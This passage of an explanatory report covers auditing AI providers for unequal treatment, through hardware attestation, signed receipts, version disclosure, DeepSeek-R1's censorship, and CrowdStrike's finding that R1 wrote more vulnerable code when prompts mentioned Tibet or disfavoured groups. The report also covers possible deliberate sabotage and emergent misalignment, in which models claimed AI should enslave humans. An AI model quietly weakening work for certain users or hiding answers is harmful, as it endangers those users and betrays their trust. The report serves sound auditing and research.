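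OpenAI has since begun to do so. It introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September and started testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The product is still in alpha and has no published price, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). In September, Anthropic announced a different protection, which stores data in customers' own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. This gives customers control over their records but doesn't show which model answered. Both companies have published white papers on private inference, Miller notes, but ordinary users of ChatGPT and Claude still can't check what they are getting.

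Other companies already sell attested services. jer and extro compare solstone with Meta's Private Processing, Tinfoil and Privatemode, as well as PCC. In September the Canadian company Cohere added hardware protection to Model Vault, which gives each business customer its own installation. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to release all the serving software as open source so that auditors can inspect it.

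The main promise of these products is that the provider can't read its customers' data, not that it treats customers equally. A separate installation for each customer can make targeting easier, because the provider knows who uses each machine. Customers would have to compare their measurements with one another, or with a shared log, to confirm that they had the same software.

The protection also fails if it is not turned on. In November 2026 a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to find out which providers leaked them. The gateway OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only on trusted hardware. According to Miller, the breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

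Miller also describes a flaw in Venice, a service that resells access to protected models. The key for encrypting each answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote it every time. An insider at Venice could have substituted their own key to read the answer, and might also have been able to alter it before passing it on. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw. The software behind these services has had only one professional audit, in 2025. Publishing code and measurements helps outsiders find problems only if someone examines them carefully.

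### What attestation leaves to trust

Anyone relying on a chip's signature has to trust the chip's maker. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the manufacturer and accepts any statement signed with its keys. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) similarly argues that using trusted hardware to verify how a model was trained shifts the user's trust from the developer to whoever backs the attestation. In Apple's own data centres this shift is small, because Apple designs the chips, signs the server software, publishes the log and supplies the devices that perform the check. Using hardware from several companies on Google Cloud spreads the trust more widely.

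Someone with physical access to a server might open the chip or tamper with its connections. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use. Duddu and He exclude side-channel attacks from the threats their design covers, and Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks as well. These exclusions matter here because a provider that owns its servers has unlimited physical access to them.

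Stealing the signing key from one chip could be enough for a targeted attack. The attacker could set up an altered server for one customer and sign a false statement that it was running the approved software. A transparency log wouldn't reveal this, because the measurement in the false statement would match a genuine entry.

A list of approved machines would let the device reject keys from any other hardware. jer and extro admit that their evidence doesn't show who owns a server or where it is, and that the app doesn't yet check AMD's list of revoked certificates. Apple tries to catch tampering early by taking high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, then checking the servers again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process.

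Hiding the user's account also doesn't remove names from the request itself. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's Mail summaries go to PCC, and an email usually contains the names of its sender and recipient. An assistant with a memory feature has to put stored information about the user into the prompt, and this can reveal the user's job, city or political views.

Tests with matched accounts are therefore still needed, but if every user's device accepts only one measurement, the test results apply to the software everyone uses. Proofs with a shared commitment offer the same benefit without trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents these proofs as a way to detect a routing service or attacker that substitutes another model.

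### Receipts and version numbers

Most providers offer neither attestation nor proofs, so customers have to rely on what the provider reports. In May 2026 Schmalbach proposed a route receipt, a short record attached to each answer that would show how the system handled the request. The receipt must show whether a fallback or safety measure affected the answer, and can also include the model requested, the model used and the service tier. It must mark anything the provider leaves out and give a reason, such as privacy or a trade secret.

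An auditor could collect receipts from matched accounts and quickly see whether one group got a different model more often. Identical receipts would be much weaker evidence that the groups got the same model, because Schmalbach's format has no field for a signature and many fields allow the answer "unknown". Even a signed receipt would only prove who made the statement, not that it was true. It would still be useful in a dispute, because the provider couldn't later deny having made the statement.

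*AEX* (2026) proposes that the provider, a gateway or a trusted execution environment sign API responses. A signature from the provider would let customers detect whether a gateway had edited the answer. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), a proposal for checking AI bills, would have the provider publish hashes of its model, its serving specification and the software that prepares requests, and sign a receipt for each call. Trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof would have to back each receipt, so the customer wouldn't have to take the provider's word for it.

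Companies currently disclose far less than this about versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) covers nine AI developers. All nine used dated or numbered versions in their APIs, but only two published a list of which version each general name, such as "gpt-5", currently pointed to. None of the seven with a comparable chatbot disclosed the exact version behind it. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months, so two customers who used that name at different times could have got different models.

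Seven of the nine companies published numerical results from safety tests, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they reached was the one tested. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version in its report on Claude Opus 4.7, but customers still had to trust that the API was serving that version with the same prompt and filters. One researcher did all the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index had changed its criteria and added new companies.

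The same model can also differ between the companies that host it. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't use. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's documentation listed it as available until 10 September. Customers who investigate such differences may face legal obstacles, because six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

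Better version records are possible. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. The hosting company Replicate identifies every version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so two customers can confirm that they requested the same one. They still have to trust Replicate to run that version, because the hash comes from the company and not from a chip that measured the software.

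## Finding out why answers differ and whether it was intended

Auditors will usually have found a reliable difference between two groups of accounts but be unable to inspect the system behind it. Few will have an attested server or a proof. The cause could be a tendency to agree with users, skewed training data, a safety filter, a local law, a product trial or a hidden instruction. The difference may also be deliberate targeting, which could be done through several of these. It is easier to identify the responsible component first and then ask whether the difference was intended.

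### The order of elimination

The auditor repeats the test several times, removing one part of the served system each time.

1. Turn off memory, custom instructions and connected services, and use new chats. If the difference disappears, it came from stored material about the user.
2. Move the attribute from the account to the prompt, for example by typing a customer's billing district into the question from an ordinary account. If the difference appears again, the model probably reacts to the information itself. If it appears only with the account data, look for something that uses this data outside the text, such as a router, filter or adapter.
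3. Call the same model through another host, with the same system prompt and settings. Another company's servers have their own filters and routing, so a difference that disappears there probably came from the first company's system.
4. If the weights are open, run the model locally. A difference that survives lies in the weights. If it vanishes, suspect the serving system.

The results narrow down the cause:

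| Cause | Results that point to it |
|---|---|
| Agreement learned in training | The difference follows opinions in the prompt, even on harmless topics, and survives locally |
| Skewed training data | It survives locally and also appears for other places or groups that people have written little about |
| Safety filter | It vanishes locally; on the provider's service, certain subjects bring refusals, errors or cut-off answers |
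| Local law | It changes with the user's country, on subjects the law covers, and other companies' services change similarly |
| Product trial | Duplicate accounts disagree with each other, and the pattern moves or fades after some weeks |
| Hidden instruction | It vanishes when the auditor supplies the whole system prompt |

Each repeat needs about as many answers as the original audit, because a real difference can fail to show up in a small sample. Suppose the first host refuses 20 of 200 questions from one group and 40 of 200 from the other, while the second refuses 22 and 34. Only the first gap is statistically significant, but the auditor can't conclude that the hosts behave differently. The gaps are 10 and 6 percentage points, and the margin of error on the 4-point difference between them is about 10 points.

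The model's version and precision must also match, or the auditor may be comparing two different models. The fourth step is impossible with closed-weight models, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that outsiders can't tell which behaviour comes from the weights and which comes from external filtering.

### When two hosts give different answers

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared hosts for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. They put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to eight models, including R1 on DeepSeek's own service and a copy hosted by Amazon. They converted every answer to an embedding and scored each model by how far its answers were from the other models':

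D(M_j) = (1/N) Σ_i [1/(K − 1)] Σ_{k≠j} distance(e_ij, e_ik)

Here e_ij is the embedding of model j's answer to question i, N is the number of questions and K is the number of models. R1 on DeepSeek's service differed significantly from the rest, but Amazon's copy didn't. The two copies were nearly indistinguishable on 100 questions about American politics. The team found that Meta's chatbot similarly gave unusual answers to 50 questions about the company, while the open version of its Llama 4 model did not.

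These results point to the serving system, but some of R1's censorship is in its weights and persists when people run the model privately. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe. They needed this filter because OpenAI's o3-mini-high had also refused about 83% of an existing set of prompts on Chinese politics, many of which were harmful in themselves.

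Only 2.7% of the censored replies were explicit refusals. In the rest, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found much the same in other Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B answered all 16 test prompts, but its answers scored 5 for political slant, against about 1 for answers to comparable questions about the West. An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed most of this censorship.

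The two findings about R1 can both be right. Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that triggered censorship, so they showed that the censorship exists in the weights but not how often ordinary questions trigger it. Arbabi and Kerschbaum measured an average and compared it with mostly Western models. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) also describes a filter on DeepSeek's API, separate from the weights, that silently discards finished answers matching politically or sexually sensitive patterns. An auditor can estimate how much a service adds to the gap in answers by subtracting the gap on a local copy of the model from the gap on the provider's service.

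### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike say they started by running the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 directly from its open weights, so that filters in DeepSeek's app or API couldn't affect the results.

The team tested R1 on 50 coding tasks. The system prompt described R1 as a helpful assistant that generates code. It could also add a setting, such as "for a financial institution", and a place or group, such as "based in Taiwan". None of these additions was relevant to the task. The team ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 prompts. An AI judge rated each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also rated, the judge was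 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with nothing added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, though the published figures give 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed largely the same pattern, often more strongly.

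R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Western models almost always wrote the code. In some cases, R1 worked out a detailed plan for the program, then replied only that it couldn't help. There was no outside filter, so this behaviour must have come from the weights.

The Washington Post reported earlier results from CrowdStrike in September 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8% of the programs DeepSeek wrote for an industrial control system had flaws, rising to 42.1% when the customer was Islamic State. DeepSeek refused 61% of requests for Islamic State and 45% for Falun Gong. The Decoder notes that Western models also refuse requests linked to terrorism, so the Islamic State refusals are weak evidence about Chinese politics.

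The September reports didn't identify the model version or how the testers accessed it. The version was probably R1, because CrowdStrike's *Prompted to Fail* (2025) describes a discussion of the R1 study recorded at the company's conference that month, and the refusal rate for Falun Gong is the same in the September reports and the R1 study. The matching rate also suggests, but doesn't establish, that the September tests used the raw weights.

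### How strong the Tibet result is

Each version of the system prompt produced 50 × 5 = 250 programs, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at baseline. If we treat the programs as independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold for a single test. But CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline, and a Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.04%.

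The comparison also changed both the industrial setting and the place. If the September figure of 22.8% comes from the same tests, the fair comparison for Tibet compares 57 vulnerable programs out of 250 with 68 out of 250, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The jump to 42.1% for Islamic State is much harder to attribute to chance.

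Mentioning an industrial sector in a prompt may have little effect by itself on how often a model writes flawed code. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested six models on nine coding tasks, using neutral prompts and prompts that mentioned sectors such as energy and nuclear power. Software that scans code for known flaws flagged 14.0% of programs from the neutral prompts and 11.4% from the sector prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant. R1 was one of the six models, but it wrote code for only 43% of prompts and 1.8% of its programs were flagged, so the study provides little evidence about R1.

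Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking an especially bad example, because the company gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. CrowdStrike wrote that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it published no figures for these broader comparisons. It probably has them, because the total of 121 fits its published list exactly if it tested 13 named organisations alone and combined 12 general settings with nine geopolitical options (12 × 9 + 13). That would mean about 3,000 programs for Tibet across all settings, enough to measure an average effect within a couple of percentage points.

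### An unsuccessful replication

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result in four ways and found no noticeable difference in any of them. They first copied CrowdStrike's method with two of its triggers and a control, using 20 tasks and five runs. They then used simple yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, tests of general programming ability, and 282 prompts from a public security benchmark. In the programming tests, R1 began refusing only when they described the customer as affiliated with "a Falun Gong terrorist group".

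The failure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because with 100 programs per condition, a test would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. Using the 282 benchmark prompts would raise this to about 64%. Another problem with the first attempt was that its judge rated 85% of the programs vulnerable even without a trigger, so an effect of similar strength would raise the rate only to about 90%. Detecting that rise reliably would take nearly 700 programs per condition.

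gersonkroiz also acknowledged that the pair had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. The effect therefore remains plausible but unconfirmed. A better replication would reuse CrowdStrike's tasks and judge, with several hundred programs for each condition.

DeepSeek had not responded when Tom's Hardware reported the September results, and no public reply appears to have followed.

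### Explanations for the weaker code

The most alarming explanation is that DeepSeek deliberately made the model write flawed code for certain users. The Washington Post raised the possibility that this was a quiet form of sabotage, which would also make those users easier to hack. Because CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, DeepSeek would have had to train such a rule into the model. About 73% of the programs for the Tibetan system were not rated vulnerable, so the sabotage would be unreliable, but that doesn't rule it out, because sabotage that worked every time would be easier to notice.

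Thin training data is a more ordinary explanation. Programmers in the United States have published far more code than programmers in Tibet, so a mention of Tibet might lead the model towards poorer examples. If so, other places with few programmers should have the same effect. CrowdStrike's list included no small region that is politically neutral in China, so testing this would require adding one, such as Bhutan or Greenland. Thin data doesn't explain why R1 planned a program for Falun Gong and then refused to provide it.

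CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It preferred the explanation that the insecure code was an unintended effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Training R1 to comply could have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association might make its code worse.

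CrowdStrike compared this to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In the original experiment, whose abstract Willison quoted in February 2025, researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. The experiment supports CrowdStrike's explanation only by analogy, because it showed that training on insecure code led to bad behaviour in general, while CrowdStrike's explanation needs political training to lead to bad code.

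Auditors can test the third explanation because R1's weights are open. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes versions of R1 that independent groups have retrained on factual answers to censored questions, which reduced political refusals and preserved the model's reasoning ability. An auditor could give one of these versions the coding tasks. If the gap for Tibet shrank while overall code quality stayed the same, political training would be the likely cause.

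CrowdStrike sells security products and is expanding into AI, so evidence that a popular coding model is risky could be good for its business. At its conference in September 2025, it introduced benchmarks, developed with Meta, for AI systems in security work (CrowdStrike, 2025). This commercial interest is a reason to ask for the full data, though the company's own explanation was more cautious than some of the political reaction. Uren quotes the Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who took the research as proof that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security".

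### Why behaviour rarely proves intent

Deliberate and accidental causes often produce the same answers. Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change an auditor's mind:

odds of intent after = odds before × P(observation | intended) / P(observation | unintended)

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a provider intends to weaken code for a certain group. The auditor then finds a gap in code quality that would be twice as likely if the provider intended it. The odds rise to 2 to 9, or an 18% chance. A genuine internal instruction to weaken the code might be 100 times as likely if the provider intended the effect, and finding one instead would raise the chance from 10% to about 92%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the type of evidence matters. Collecting more answers would make the auditor surer that the gap exists, but it wouldn't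 settle whether the provider intended it, because a side effect of training could still explain the gap.

DeepSeek-R1's political answers skip the model's normal reasoning, resemble official statements and match what Chinese law requires, while other companies' models answer the same prompts normally. This combination is hard to produce by accident, so DeepSeek very likely meant to restrict political content. The same evidence doesn't show that it meant to weaken anyone's code, so an auditor has to judge intent separately for each behaviour, even within one model.

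Knowing where a difference arises doesn't show whether it was intended either. Some of the political differences Timoneda found came from models running locally, and a difference that exists only on the provider's servers could still be a bug or a random trial.

An accidental disparity becomes deliberate if the company learns of it and decides to keep it. An auditor should therefore record when the company received the evidence and repeat the test after the next update.

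### Evidence that can show intent

The strongest evidence is often a company's own description of its practices, as when Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden limits in a system card. A disclosed policy shows that the company intended the treatment, but the auditor still has to check whether that policy explains the difference in question.

A published or leaked system prompt can show that someone wrote an instruction, but it may not show who approved it. xAI, for example, described one change to Grok as unauthorised. A prompt that the model itself prints is weaker evidence because the model may have invented parts of it. With an open-weight model, the auditor can add the suspected instruction to a clean local copy. If the same difference appears, the instruction is enough to explain it. The auditor then needs evidence that the affected accounts received the instruction at the time of the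 test.

Internal records can connect an effect to a decision. The most useful are change logs, routing rules, experiment assignments, training instructions and staff messages discussing them. Meta's internal documents, for example, included a reason for cleaning up the results of searches Japanese regulators were making, which nobody could have learned from the search results alone. Records can also help clear a company. If the assignment log shows that the affected accounts were randomly assigned to a trial, targeting is much less likely.

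Whistleblowers can reveal that such records exist and where to look. One employee's recollection may be mistaken or cover only part of the system, so it is best to check it against documents and the dates when the answers changed.

Regulators and courts can compel disclosure. The FTC's October 2026 orders on personalised pricing are one example, and in American lawsuits each side can ask a court to make the other hand over relevant documents. Chinese rules require AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, according to CrowdStrike, but this doesn't give foreign customers any access. An audit can make these powers more effective by showing which accounts got different answers and when, so that a regulator can ask for the routing and experiment records for those accounts instead of all of them.

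### How to report a finding

A report should begin by stating what the auditor tested, including the model version, the host, the access route, the dates and the full system prompt. Arbabi and Kerschbaum warn that a claim about "a model" can mislead if it doesn't name the deployment. For example, "R1 censors Chinese politics" could refer to the weights, DeepSeek's API or its app, and these give different results.

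The report should then list what stayed the same between the groups and what didn't. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran checked their sector prompts and found that for six of the nine tasks they had also changed details such as the inputs the program had to accept. They disclosed this and relied on a second set of prompts that changed only the terminology, which gave a flaw rate of 13.2%, close to the 14.0% for neutral prompts. They also released their prompts, generated code and analysis scripts so others can check or repeat the work.

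The auditor should report the size of the effect in the first summary, as two rates with the number of answers and a margin of error. A relative increase alone can make a small gap sound large. The auditor should also give the number of attributes tested and the results for all of them, including those that showed no difference.

The write-up then lists the causes that the tests excluded and those they left open. Readers tend to forget the causes left open. FDD (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, presented CrowdStrike's work as highlighting the threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese models. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US government commission in April 2026, cited the same work as showing that DeepSeek's model writes more vulnerable code when told it is working for Tibetans or Uyghurs. Readers are less likely to forget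 the main uncertainty if it is in the same sentence as the result.

Before publishing, the auditor should send the provider the prompts, times and account details and allow it reasonable time to reply. The provider may be able to identify a trial or a bug within days. If it doesn't answer, the report should record when the auditor asked and should not treat the silence as a confession or a denial.

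Under these rules, a short report of the Tibet result might read: "We ran the open weights of DeepSeek-R1 (671B) on 50 coding tasks, five times each. An AI judge rated 27% of programs vulnerable when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, and 19% when it mentioned no customer or place (difference 8 points, 95% interval roughly 1 to 16). This was one of 120 comparisons. The test did not involve DeepSeek's servers or account data. We have not separated the effect of mentioning Tibet from that of mentioning an industrial setting, or the effect of political training from that of sparse training data. We have no evidence that DeepSeek intended the difference. DeepSeek did not reply to a request for comment."
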